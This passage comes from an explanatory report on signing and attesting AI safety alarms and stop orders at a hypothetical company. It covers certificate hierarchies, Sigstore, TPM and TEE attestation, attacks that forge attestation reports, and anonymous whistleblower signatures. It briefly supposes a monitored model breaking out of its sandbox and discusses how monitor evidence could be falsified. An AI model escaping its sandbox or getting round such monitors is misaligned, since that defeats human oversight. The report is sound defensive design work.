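A mistake or a break-in at the staff authority could also give Robinson a certificate that lists stop orders. Larkfield can guard against this with certificate policies, which are identifiers for the rules under which an authority issued a certificate. When the root certifies an authority, it can list the policies that certificates further down may use. The checking software then accepts only the policies that the whole chain supports. If the staff authority's certificate lists only "ordinary staff" and the control program requires "safety orders", the program will reject any stop order that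 relies on a certificate from the staff authority.

A recent standard for industrial equipment, originally motivated in part by railway automation, comes close to what Larkfield needs. *X.509 Certificate Extended Key Usage (EKU) for Configuration, Updates, and Safety-Critical Communication* (Brockhaus and Goltzsche, 2025) defines certificate purposes for signing configuration files, software updates and lists of trust anchors, and one for safety-critical communication. Brockhaus and Goltzsche, who both work for the Siemens group, warn that unless certificates are restricted to such purposes, a device might accept a new list of trust anchors from a service whose certificate was only meant for signing code.

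Their safety purpose is for identifying the two ends of a connection, such as a train and a control centre. Larkfield can't simply adopt it, because a stop order needs a signature that stays with the message when somebody forwards it. Larkfield's own purpose works inside the company, but Brockhaus and Goltzsche advise against relying on private purposes elsewhere, since other people's software may not recognise them. Two companies and a regulator that wanted to exchange stop orders would first have to agree on a shared purpose.

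### Persons and roles

Larkfield can issue a safety certificate to a person, such as John Robinson, or to a role, such as "duty safety officer". With a personal certificate, the recipient knows whom to telephone and hold responsible, and she can consider how often Robinson has been right. When he leaves, Larkfield revokes the certificate. The standard has a reason code for this, "affiliationChanged", and another, "privilegeWithdrawn", for someone who stays but loses the job that went with the key. Recipients then have to get used to Robinson's successor, who has no record.

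A role certificate avoids this interruption. The control program needs only one rule, that the duty safety officer may stop a model, so nobody has to reconfigure it when the shift changes. Keeping one key on a computer that all the officers share is a poor way to set this up, although it is the most obvious. If six officers share the key and one of them signs a disastrous stop order, the signature doesn't show which one did. Larkfield also has to replace the key whenever an officer leaves, because that officer may have taken a copy, so it loses much of the continuity it wanted.

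Giving each officer a separate key is better, with a certificate that lasts for one shift and contains the officer's role but not her name. The standard allows an authority to issue several certificates in the same name to the same subject, and here the subject is the role. Each certificate has its own serial number, and the safety authority records which officer received it. When an officer leaves, only one of the six keys is affected. Outsiders see only the role, but Larkfield can identify the officer, so an officer who sends an unwelcome alarm is not anonymous to her employer.

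IBM signs its Granite models under a role identity. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions, for a feature the company still labels experimental, tell users to check that the signer was "Granite.Preview@ibm.com", logged in through IBM's own service. This shows users that somebody with access to that account signed the model, but not which employee.

Keys tied to roles are probably better for stop orders, and keys tied to people for researchers' alarms, because an alarm is easier to judge when the recipient knows who sent it.

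### Three other ways to bind a key

Larkfield could skip the hierarchy, publish a single public key and ask each recipient to store it. An attacker would then have no authority to break into. A regulator who supervises a dozen companies could easily keep a dozen keys, and could confirm each by telephone.

If all 50 of Larkfield's safety signers share one key, recipients can't tell whether the monitor or a researcher signed an alarm. If each signer has a separate key, each of the four relying parties has to store 50 keys instead of one root, and update its list whenever a key changes.

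**Sigstore.** Sigstore is a free service, popular with open-source programmers, that replaces long-lived keys with a login. A researcher who used it to sign an alarm would go through these steps:

1. She logs in with an existing account, for example at Google, GitHub or her employer, and the login provider gives her software a token that confirms it.
2. Her software generates a new key pair in memory and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio.
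3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that contains her account name and the login provider. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page, it is valid for 10 minutes. Fulcio also enters it in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can inspect and to which the operator can only add.
4. Her software signs the alarm and sends the signature and certificate to a second log, which returns a signed statement of the time.

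Her software never writes the private key to disk, and she doesn't need it again. The recipient checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that it names the expected account and provider, that it is in the log, and that the logged time falls within the certificate's 10-minute lifetime. The log also solves the lawyer's problem in December, because it shows that the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Sigstore's designers chose short-lived certificates to avoid needing revocation.

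The login provider now performs the enrolment step. Sigstore's *Security model* treats a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof that the signer owns the account. Sigstore's *Threat Model* accordingly states that an attacker who takes over an account can sign whatever that account may sign, and that an attacker who takes over the provider can do this for every account there. If Larkfield runs its own login service, that service's administrators can sign alarms as any researcher. The log would contain evidence of this, but only someone monitoring it would notice, and Sigstore leaves monitoring to the account owners.

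Two features suit signing software better than signing alarms. First, the public log would reveal that an account at Larkfield had signed something at 02:14, though not the text, because the log contains only the hash. Larkfield could prevent this by running a private copy of the service, but outsiders would then have to trust what Larkfield said about its own log unless one of them could inspect it. Second, the login provider, Fulcio and the logs must all be reachable at the moment of signing. A monitor that has just detected a model breaking out of its sandbox may be on a network that somebody is disconnecting, so it would be sensible to keep a conventional certificate in reserve.

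Many programmers have preferred this trade-off. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports 46 million signatures within 13 months of Sigstore's release in 2021. But *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026), which examined about 3,900 discussions of problems with Sigstore and four similar systems, found that the work has partly moved elsewhere. Complaints were especially common about command-line tools, policy configuration and verification. In Larkfield's case, researchers would no longer have keys to lose, but the regulator's staff would have to write rules about which accounts, from which login providers, may send which messages.

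Workload identity lets a program such as a monitor prove its identity without a password stored in its files, where it could be stolen. Under SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, the surrounding system confirms the program's identity. In a typical installation, a small agent on each machine checks details of the program requesting an identity, such as its user account and the software package it came from. If these match an entry that an administrator has registered, the program receives a certificate that may last only an hour, and the agent renews it automatically.

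The name in the certificate looks like a web address, such as "spiffe://larkfield.example/safety/night-monitor". Standard limits on names apply only to the host part, here "larkfield.example". They can restrict an authority to Larkfield names but can't stop it from certifying a test rig as the night monitor, so the recipient has to check the full name herself.

SPIFFE suits a company with thousands of programs that start and stop all day. Its weak point is the administrator, who can register the wrong program or tamper with the agent, though secure hardware can make tampering harder. Because the certificates expire quickly, an alarm that somebody may have to check next month also needs a trustworthy record of when it was signed. Sigstore accepts SPIFFE identities as logins for machines, so the two systems can work together.

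### Signed models

The closest practice already in use in AI is signing model files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A model may consist of many large files, so the signing software hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. To verify the model, the recipient's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. The format lets the signer use a company hierarchy, a single bare key or Sigstore as the trust anchor.

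NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's public certificate and check models against it, which is close to the method of one published key. The certificate comes from an NVIDIA server over HTTPS, so a first-time user relies on the web's certificate authorities and on nobody having broken into that server. A user who had saved an earlier copy would notice if an attacker replaced the certificate.

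Google worked on the signing software with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. When Google announced the first stable version, it recommended Sigstore as the default method and said it planned to build the software into the sites where people download models. The announcement does not commit Google to signing its own models.

A valid signature on a model shows that the files are the ones the keyholder signed. The signer needn't be the model's developer; one of NVIDIA's examples of a signed model is Meta's Llama 3.1. A signature also doesn't show that the model is safe. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, notes that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. An insider could also have altered the model after training but before signing, so the paper recommends signing as early as possible.

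CoSAI wants developers to sign further claims, such as a model's score on a test. Each has the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". The recipient first decides whether she trusts A, then checks the signature, and trusts A less if the claim turns out to be false. An alarm has the same form, with "copied login credentials" as the property and the monitor as A. The tools for signing models could therefore be used to sign evaluation results and alarms with little change.

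Experience with signed models suggests that getting recipients to check signatures will be harder than getting senders to sign. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers have begun to sign their models, but that checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual job. Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied quantized models, which are compressed copies, often made by third parties, that fit on smaller computers. Of 198 of the most popular collections on Hugging Face, none recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to recreate them exactly and compare. In a trial on four collections, Liu and Tsai recreated seven of eight files after working out two missing settings, so better records would help a great deal.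 Until records improve, an evaluator's signed test result for the original model is weak evidence about a compressed copy.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights, any compressed copy and the deployment to each output. Its keys form a hierarchy much like Larkfield's, with a root that lasts for years, keys for each model family that last for months, and keys for each deployment that last for days or weeks. The document is one person's draft, which anybody may submit, although it looks like an internet standard. The March 2026 version was due to expire that October and, according to its front page, should be cited only as "work in progress".

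Liu and Tsai also point out that the draft records which program compressed a model but too little about the conditions under which it ran. An outsider therefore couldn't repeat the process to confirm the result and would have to trust the signer. Larkfield can borrow the draft's key lifetimes and its practice of numbering and dating every signed output, but a regulator shouldn't yet treat conformity with the draft as evidence of anything.

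## What does secure hardware add, and whom must one then trust?

Larkfield's certificates assume that nobody else has a copy of the monitor's private key and that the machine with the key still runs the program the company approved. If the key is in an ordinary file, an intruder with an administrator's password can copy it. She can also replace the program and leave the key where it is. Secure hardware can prevent the copying, and it can expose the replacement through attestation, in which the hardware signs a report identifying itself and the software it is running. A device that prevents copying doesn't always provide attestation.

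### Keeping a key inside a device

To prevent copying, the device generates the key pair internally and never releases the private half. The monitor's software sends it the hash of an alarm and gets a signature back. Larkfield would use three kinds of device:

| Device | What it is | Whose keys it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module | A tamper-resistant box or card for servers | The root and the certificate authorities |
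| Security token | A small device, often on a keyring, that plugs into a laptop | Researchers and safety officers |
| Trusted platform module (TPM) | A chip on a computer's circuit board | The monitor |

An intruder who takes over the monitor's computer can still have the TPM sign any text she likes. But she loses that ability when Larkfield shuts her out, whereas with a copied key she could keep signing until the certificate expired. Many tokens sign only when somebody touches them, which also stops an intruder working remotely at night. Most tokens have no screen, though, so a researcher has to trust her laptop to send the token the same text it shows her.

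Anyone can generate a key in software and claim that it came from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Microsoft's *TPM Key Attestation* describes a feature that lets a company's certificate authority check the claim and record the result in the key's certificate. The check relies on trusting the chip's manufacturer.

### From the manufacturer's root to one chip

Chip makers run hierarchies much like Larkfield's. For the TPM in one of NVIDIA's network switches, an NVIDIA root authority certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies factory authorities, which certify a key in each device.

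A TPM's endorsement key identifies it, and the manufacturer sets that key and issues a certificate for it. According to Intel's *Physical TPM Attestation Keys and certificates*, Intel's checking service compares the certificate with a public list of known TPM makers' authorities, so those authorities are the trust anchors.

Most endorsement keys can decrypt but can't sign, because the manufacturer restricts their use. The TPM generates another key, the attestation key, to sign its reports, and somebody then has to establish that both keys are in the same chip. Google's *Credential Activation* explains the procedure. At Larkfield it would go like this:

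1. The monitor's computer sends the safety authority the endorsement key's certificate, the public half of the attestation key, and a list of the attestation key's properties, for instance that it can't leave the chip.
2. The authority checks the certificate against its list of manufacturers.
3. It picks a random secret and encrypts it in a challenge that depends on both keys and on the listed properties.
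4. The TPM decrypts the challenge, but releases the secret only if it holds an attestation key that matches exactly.
5. The computer returns the secret, and the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

An impostor without the chip can't decrypt the challenge. One who has a genuine TPM but made the attestation key in software also fails, because the chip holds no matching key and won't release the secret. This second protection works only if the chip behaves as specified, and the authority relies on the manufacturer's assurance that it does.

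A further reason for separate keys is privacy, since anyone who saw the same endorsement key twice would know it was the same device. A 2015 specification for security tokens by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, lets a device generate many attestation keys and show its endorsement key only to a trusted certifier, which issues certificates for them. (Other methods hide which device signed even from the party that checks the signature.)

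However, the attestation key can't be used to sign the text of an alarm. In a technical blog post, Chiang divides TPM keys into restricted keys, which sign only the chip's own statements and challenges, and unrestricted keys, which are for general use. The attestation key is restricted because an intruder could otherwise write a false report that the monitor's software was in order and have the chip sign it. The monitor therefore needs a separate, unrestricted key in the same TPM to sign alarms. The chip uses the attestation key to certify that this signing key is in the TPM, and Larkfield's safety authority certifies that it belongs to the monitor.

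### Reporting what software is running

A computer with a TPM can keep a record of its own start-up. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and only then starts it. The bootloader does the same for the operating system, which can do the same for the monitor program. Each hash goes to a register in the TPM. Software can't write a value of its choice into this register, but can only extend it. If *r* is the current value and *m* is the hash of the next program, then

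new *r* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

Suppose an intruder has replaced the bootloader. The read-only code hashes the replacement before it runs, so the register holds the wrong value before the intruder's code can interfere. The intruder then has no practical way to find further values that would restore the correct one.

On request, the TPM uses its attestation key to sign the register's value and a random number from the requester, which shows that the report is new. The recipient compares the register's value with the one expected for the approved software. Changing one byte of the monitor changes the value, and so does a legitimate security patch, so Larkfield has to announce new expected values with every update or its genuine reports will fail the comparison.

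The report has two gaps. First, nothing measures the read-only code, which is part of the hardware root of trust because only the manufacturer vouches for it. Second, the register records programs as they were when they loaded, so an intruder who later exploits a flaw in the running monitor may leave no trace in the register.

Server processors can produce similar reports about part of a machine. A trusted execution environment is a region that the processor isolates from everything else on the computer, including the operating system and its administrators. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The processor measures the code that goes into the region and signs the result with a key whose certificate chain ends at the manufacturer's root.

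AI chips now have comparable features. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes those of one widely used chip. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private identity key into fuses on each chip, keeps the public half, and destroys every other copy of the private half. When the chip starts, a fixed component blocks any firmware (the chip's internal software) that NVIDIA has not signed. At each full reset, the chip derives an attestation key and certifies it with the identity key. To request a report, a user sends a random number of at least 128 bits, and the chip signs that number together with its measurements. The user's software, or a service that NVIDIA runs, then follows the certificates to NVIDIA's root, checks for revocations, and compares the measurements with the expected ones.

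In this mode, the H100 needs a processor with its own trusted execution environment, so a program that uses both relies on two manufacturers' roots. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the processor and the NVIDIA chip together.

### Who checks the report?

Few regulators will want to keep lists of chip makers' keys and expected register values. The standard description of how to divide the work is RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures), an architecture that Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out for the IETF, the internet's main standards body. Here are its principal roles, with one way to fill them at Larkfield:

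| Role | Task | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The monitor's machine |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to do so honestly | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Lists the expected measurements | Larkfield, after the evaluator has reviewed the monitor's code |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and signs a result | The outside evaluator |
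| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The regulator |

The evaluator keeps the manufacturer's key as a trust anchor, and the regulator needs only the evaluator's key, but she depends on the evaluator to check properly. If Larkfield itself were the verifier, the regulator would have only Larkfield's assurance that its own machine was in order, and the hardware would add nothing for her.

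The report can reach the regulator by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the monitor sends its evidence to the evaluator in advance, gets a signed result, and attaches that result to its alarms. In the background-check model, the monitor attaches the raw evidence to the alarm, and the regulator forwards it to the evaluator. The background check gives fresher information but fails if nobody at the evaluator is reachable at 02:14. The monitor could use the passport model, renewing its result every hour when it sends its all-clear, and the regulator could run a background check the next morning.

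### Tying the report to an alarm

A genuine hardware report and a genuine alarm don't prove much if an attacker can combine the report from one machine with an alarm from another. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes a way to tie such things together, starting from a signed record of what an AI agent did, who authorised it, and the outcome. The software that ran the agent also writes this record, so if somebody has swapped the model, the record can be validly signed and still wrong. Sokolov compares the record to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and the hardware report to a flight recorder that somebody else built and sealed.

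To bind the two, the computer hashes the record's outcome together with a random number from the party doing the checking, and the TPM includes the result in the report it signs. Sokolov tested four cases:

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Approved software, new random number | Attested |
| A different measurement in the place reserved for the model | Contested |
| An old report in answer to a new random number | Expired |
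| A forged outcome alongside a genuine report | Rejected |

The test used a software imitation of a TPM and an invented value in place of the model's measurement, so it shows only that the procedure works as designed. The binding method is older, as Sokolov says. His contribution is to combine it with a governance record and give the reader a verdict on each. Larkfield could put an alarm in place of the outcome. The regulator should then treat "contested" as a reason to investigate the monitor at once, but shouldn't discard the alarm, because a damaged monitor may still have detected something.

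*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest working system to an attested monitor, which runs on real hardware. The system is meant to let an AI agent's users check that a particular safety filter processed each answer. The agent and an open-source filter run in a trusted execution environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each signed report contains a measurement of the filter program and a hash of the user's question and the answer. The check caught all 210 simulated attacks that changed the filter, the report or the answer. Answering and filtering took about a third longer, and the report added a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.19 an hour, which is little for an AI company but about 18 times the price of a small ordinary machine that could have run the agent.

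In the tests, the content filter caught only 54% of the unsafe material, and 41% of its warnings were wrong. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the system as "proof of safety". Because the filter's code is public, a dishonest developer can also test unsafe material against it until something gets through. Larkfield could reduce this risk by showing the monitor's code only to the evaluator, who would confirm the expected measurement to everyone else.

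### What the hardware can't vouch for

For alarm 418, the regulator could thus learn that the approved version of the monitor produced exactly this text on a genuine machine, but not whether the monitor had been reading true data. The monitor works from logs, and whoever controls the log server can insert an invented theft of credentials or leave out a real one without changing how the hardware report looks. If the report also includes a hash of the logs, as the one by Jin and colleagues does for the user's question, Larkfield can't later show investigators different logs. The machines that write the logs can attest to their own software too, but the data they receive could still be false.

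The attestation report is also less informative when the monitor is an AI model. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) points out that attesting to fixed, deterministic code comes close to attesting to its behaviour, because the code determines what the program will do. This doesn't hold for an AI agent, since the regulator may know exactly which weights were loaded and still have little idea how the model will assess an unusual log.

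A manufacturer's certificate also does not show whose machine it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network. Every healthy laptop of the same make passes the manufacturer's check, including those that belong to strangers. A rival who got hold of Larkfield's monitor program could likewise buy the same model of server, run the program on it, and feed it false logs. The resulting alarm would carry a valid hardware report, and the regulator could reject it only because Larkfield's safety authority has never certified that machine.

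Larkfield's own hierarchy must therefore still connect the device to the company and to a person responsible for it. Kurtz and Krawiecka say that attestation has no governance value for an agent that nobody has registered or taken ownership of. The hardware does make the connection more secure. When the authority enrols the monitor, it can record the chip's endorsement key instead of a serial number in the inventory. If an engineer later relabels a test rig as the live monitor, the rig will fail the challenge because it has a different chip.

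Some operators replace the vendor's certificate with their own. The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, is drafting a specification for this. The operator checks the vendor's certificate when the device arrives, then issues its own certificate for the device, so that later checks rely on the operator's root instead of the vendor's. Trust in the vendor becomes "point-in-time", so a later break-in at the vendor doesn't affect devices already in service.

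This suits Larkfield better than it suits the regulator. If every check ends in Larkfield's root, a dishonest Larkfield could certify a piece of software as if it were a chip. The regulator should ask for the manufacturer's chain as well as Larkfield's, or certify the device herself, since the draft allows a device to have several such certificates at once. Not all hardware allows the second option. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a network adapter with room for customers' certificates beside NVIDIA's own, but the company's 2026 documentation says that another NVIDIA component supports only certificates that NVIDIA provides.

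### Trusting the manufacturer and whoever holds the machine

Sokolov writes that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", to the vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence. A vendor that generates keys outside the chips and copies them in at the factory has to keep them secret during the transfer. Even if each chip generates its own key, Birkholz and colleagues note, the factory still has to stop anyone from inserting their own public key for certification. A customer can't check afterwards that NVIDIA destroyed its copies of a private key.

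Independent researchers can't check much of the rest. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a study by IBM and Ohio State University, tried to reconstruct how the H100's protections work and found most of the relevant parts closed and largely undocumented. A talk the researchers cite and NVIDIA's patents differ on which component inside the chip performs attestation, though they thought the difference unimportant for security because both candidates are inside the trusted part. NVIDIA makes the chip, signs its firmware and runs what Nertney calls the primary service for checking reports, so a user who accepts all the defaults relies on NVIDIA for most of the RATS roles.

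In autumn 2025, three attacks showed that one must trust whoever holds the machine as well as its maker. Battering RAM and WireTap affected older servers. TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published in October, affected current ones too. With physical access and cheap equipment, the researchers could extract secret keys from environments that were supposed to protect them. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post on the findings, they forged a report with meaningless measurements that passed Intel's check at the highest level of trust. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that they had also broken attestation for NVIDIA's chips, because that attestation depends on the processor beside the chip.

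The vendors didn't dispute the findings. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel replied that its products were still not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory, and said the countermeasures the researchers recommended would probably be expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2026 other researchers forged attestation reports for AMD servers without physical access, though they still needed control of the host system.

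How much this matters to the regulator depends on whom she suspects. If she worries about a distant rival, the monitor's hardware report is still good evidence, provided she accepts reports only from the particular chip that Larkfield enrolled. Otherwise, someone could use a key extracted from any genuine processor of the same make to sign for a monitor that doesn't exist. But if she worries that Larkfield itself will tamper with the monitor, to suppress an alarm or to deny one later, the report is much weaker evidence, because Larkfield's engineers have all the physical access they need.

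She could ask Larkfield to place the machine with the outside evaluator, or in a sealed cage that she inspects. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that hardware used in checks between states should likewise make tampering evident, because nobody can make it impossible. Neither location would guarantee that an alarm gets out. Nertney lists denial of service as out of scope for the H100, and whoever runs the host can cut off its network or power. The regulator therefore still has to watch for a missing all-clear.

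Renting the machine from a cloud provider also takes it out of Larkfield's possession, but the regulator then has to trust the provider, as Jin and colleagues had to trust AWS to measure their code correctly. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon rent out trusted execution environments but don't extend them to the ready-made AI models offered through their main model services. If Larkfield's monitor sends logs to such a model to assess, the hardware report covers the monitor's own program but not the model that decided whether to raise the alarm.

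## Can an alarm be proved genuine without revealing who raised it?

Larkfield has little reason to hide which machine raised alarm 418. But suppose Chloe, a researcher, wants to report the same credential theft and fears her managers will fire her for it. The regulator needs to know that the report comes from inside Larkfield, but can often act on it without knowing who sent it. A personal certificate can't prove that the signer works at Larkfield without also revealing that she is Chloe.

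A go-between can separate proof that the signer is an employee from proof of who she is. Chloe shows her certificate to the outside evaluator, who signs a statement that a Larkfield employee made the report and leaves out her name. This needs no new cryptography, but the evaluator now knows who she is, and a court could order it to name her. *Selfhood in the Shadows*, Trapp's account of tools that a Harvard laboratory built for the whistleblowing nonprofit Psst, describes the same problem for journalists. They have to learn enough about a source to believe the complaint, and may then be subpoenaed for what they learned.

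Ring signatures, group signatures and direct anonymous attestation let Chloe prove membership without such a go-between, or limit what it can find out.

### A ring of three keys

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman Kalai, 2001) introduced ring signatures. The signer picks a set of people that includes herself, called the ring, and signs with her own private key and the other members' public keys. The others don't have to agree, or even know. Anyone can verify that a member of the ring signed the message, but can't tell which one.

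The method joins the keys in a loop. Suppose the ring consists of Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose RSA keys have the exponent 3 and the unrealistically small moduli 33, 85 and 55. Anyone can cube a number and find the remainder after dividing by Ana's modulus. If the modulus were a realistic size, only Ana could start with a remainder and find a number whose cube produces it.

The loop also needs a way to scramble numbers that depends on the text of the alarm. Say that the alarm's hash is 13, and that to scramble a number one multiplies it by 7, adds 13 and keeps the last two digits. (Real schemes use a cipher with the hash as its key.) Chloe then takes these steps:

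1. She picks a random starting number, 20.
2. For Ana, she picks a random number, 4. Its cube, 64, leaves the remainder 31 when divided by 33. She adds 31 to 20, which makes 51, and scrambles that to 70.
3. For Ben, she picks 5. Its cube, 125, leaves 40 when divided by 85. She adds 40 to 70, keeps the last two digits, 10, and scrambles them to 83.
4. Her own step now has to lead from 83 back to 20. The only number that scrambles to 20 is 1, so she has to add 18, because 83 + 18 = 101.
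5. With her private key, she finds a number whose cube leaves the remainder 18 when divided by 55. It is 17.

The signature consists of the three public keys, the starting number 20, and the numbers 4, 5 and 17. The regulator's software cubes each number, goes round the loop and checks that the result is 20. Nothing in the signature shows that Chloe picked 4 and 5 at random but calculated 17. She came last in this example, but she can also run the scrambling backwards, so the signer can be anywhere in the loop.

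An outsider could pick two of the numbers freely, but the loop then fixes the third remainder, and without a private key she can't find a number that produces that remainder. Altering the text changes the hash and the scrambling, so the loop no longer closes.

Ana or Ben could have produced a signature with exactly the same numbers as Chloe's, so Larkfield couldn't tell from it which of the three had signed, even with unlimited computing power or copies of all three private keys.

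However, *Privacy on the Blockchain* (Mercer, 2016) describes this protection as anonymity within an anonymity set, the group of people among whom the signer hides, and other evidence can shrink that set. If the alarm quotes a log that only Ben and Chloe could read, Larkfield has two suspects, even if the ring has 50 people.

Basic ring signatures also don't show whether two alarms have the same author. Chloe could send five and look like five worried colleagues. Yu, Jie and Li (2025), in *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption*, review variants that limit such abuse:

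- A linkable ring signature contains a tag computed from the signer's private key. The tag is the same on all her messages, so recipients can count authors.
- A traceable ring signature exposes a member who signs two different messages under the same label, for instance two contradictory statements about one incident.
- A deniable ring signature lets each member prove whether or not she signed.

These variants also weaken the signer's protection. Anyone who gets Chloe's private key can recompute her tag and find every alarm she has sent. With deniable signatures, Larkfield could ask everybody in the ring to prove they hadn't signed, and whoever refused would be the obvious suspect.

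Yu and colleagues use a traceable scheme in a design for reports to government. A supervisor can retrieve a report only if a set number of supervisors agree. But the reporter first logs in to a government website, which may identify her before any ring exists. The authority also chooses the other members of her ring, which gives it some control over how well she can hide.

### Group signatures

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst published a different solution in *Group signatures* (1991), ten years before ring signatures. Only members of the group can sign, and the recipient can't discover which member did, but somebody can open the signature if necessary and reveal the signer. *Foundations of Group Signatures* describes a scheme in which each member has her own secret signing key, anyone can verify signatures with a single group public key, and a manager has another secret key for identifying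 the signer.

Such schemes commonly use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When Chloe joins the group, the manager gives her a certificate. To sign an alarm, her software encrypts her identity so that only the manager can read it, and attaches a proof that the encrypted identity belongs to the signer and that she has a valid certificate. The regulator checks the proof with the group public key, without seeing a list of members. In modern schemes, the signature is the same size whether the group has 50 members or 5,000.

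If Larkfield is the manager, it can secretly identify Chloe as the signer whenever it gets a copy of her alarm. Some schemes therefore have one manager admit members and another open signatures to reveal who signed. Larkfield could admit members, since it knows who works there, and an outside lawyer could open signatures. Well-designed schemes also prevent the manager from framing a member for a message she didn't sign.

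### Direct anonymous attestation

Direct anonymous attestation lets a device prove that it is genuine without saying which device it is. A certifier that vouches for a TPM's attestation keys can still connect them to the chip. Direct anonymous attestation removes that possibility:

1. The chip generates a secret and proves to an issuer that it is a genuine chip.
2. The issuer signs the secret without seeing it.
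3. Whenever the chip signs a message, it also gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has a secret with the issuer's signature on it. The proof contains neither the secret nor the issuer's signature, so even the issuer can't tell which chip made it.

The recipient can ask the chip to use a particular label, such as "Larkfield, November 2026". The chip combines the label with its secret to produce a pseudonym, which stays the same as long as the label does. The regulator could then count how many of Larkfield's monitors raised an alarm in November without learning which ones, and she couldn't link them to alarms raised under December's label.

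Larkfield's safety authority could act as the issuer for staff laptops. Chloe's laptop could then prove that it belongs to the company, but not who was typing.

The three methods differ in who can identify the signer and what happens when somebody leaves:

| | Ring signature | Group signature | Direct anonymous attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can unmask the signer? | Nobody | The manager, or a separate opener | Nobody |
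| Can the recipient link two messages? | Only in linkable variants | No, though the opener can | Only if the chip used the same label |
| How does one remove a member? | Recipients refuse rings that contain the old key | The manager revokes the membership | Recipients reject a secret that has leaked, or the issuer starts a new group |

Removing a member from a ring is awkward because, as Rivest and colleagues stress, a ring has no manager and no revocation procedure. With direct anonymous attestation, recipients can test signatures against a secret that an attacker has extracted from a chip and published. If they don't know the secret, the basic scheme gives them no way to exclude only that chip.

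### Who says which keys belong to staff?

An outsider could generate three key pairs, label them Ana, Ben and Chloe, and produce a valid ring signature, so the regulator still needs a trust anchor to know that the keys in the ring belong to Larkfield's employees. For a group signature, she needs to know that the group public key is the real one and that the group's manager admits only staff. Of the six claims behind an alarm, these methods change only the third, from "this key belongs to Chloe" to "this key belongs to someone on the list".

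Larkfield is the obvious keeper of the list, but it can abuse the list in two ways. Suppose it publishes 200 staff keys, 190 of which it made for invented employees. Chloe believes she is hiding among 200 people, but the company knows that its own 190 keys didn't sign, so it has only ten suspects. It can also use the invented employees to send reassuring reports, or silly alarms that discredit the channel.

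Larkfield could also split the list by team, giving each of ten teams a version with only five names, so that Chloe's ring would show which team she is in. Giving each team its own group public key would have the same effect.

A transparency log makes splitting harder, because Chloe and the regulator can check that they have the same list as everybody else. The log doesn't reveal padding, since an invented employee looks the same in it as a real one. To check for padding, the regulator could compare the number of names on the list with the number of people on the company's payroll, or pick names at random and ask to meet those employees. She could also take control of the list away from the company, which is part of the wider question of who should control the root.

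Even an honest list protects Chloe less the second time. If she sends one alarm in March and another in November, and the texts make it clear that they have the same author, readers know the author is on both lists and can rule out everyone who joined or left in between.

AI company staff don't use ring signatures, probably mainly because they lack a suitable set of keys. The cryptocurrency Monero uses ring signatures on a large scale, but its keys aren't tied to real people's names. Staff would need long-lived public keys that outsiders could connect to named employees. Larkfield's internal certificates are a possible source, but most last only a week. A security token that makes ordinary signatures may also be unable to do the different calculation a ring signature requires.

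One alternative is Nostr, a decentralised social network whose users hold their own key pairs. The tool Nostringer makes ring signatures with these keys. Any user can include any other in a ring without asking, which would hide an employee well if enough of her colleagues had accounts. But Nostr has only a few thousand users, few of whom are likely to work at AI companies, and nobody has formally audited Nostringer's security. The servers that relay messages can also see who sends them, so a whistleblower would have to hide her internet connection too. Staff could instead use the keys in Signal, the encrypted messaging app, which many of them may already have. A journalist with enough employees among her contacts could then check a ring. The journalist would have to confirm that each contact was an employee, and somebody would have to write software to extract the keys, which the normal app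 doesn't display.

### Proving membership with a company login

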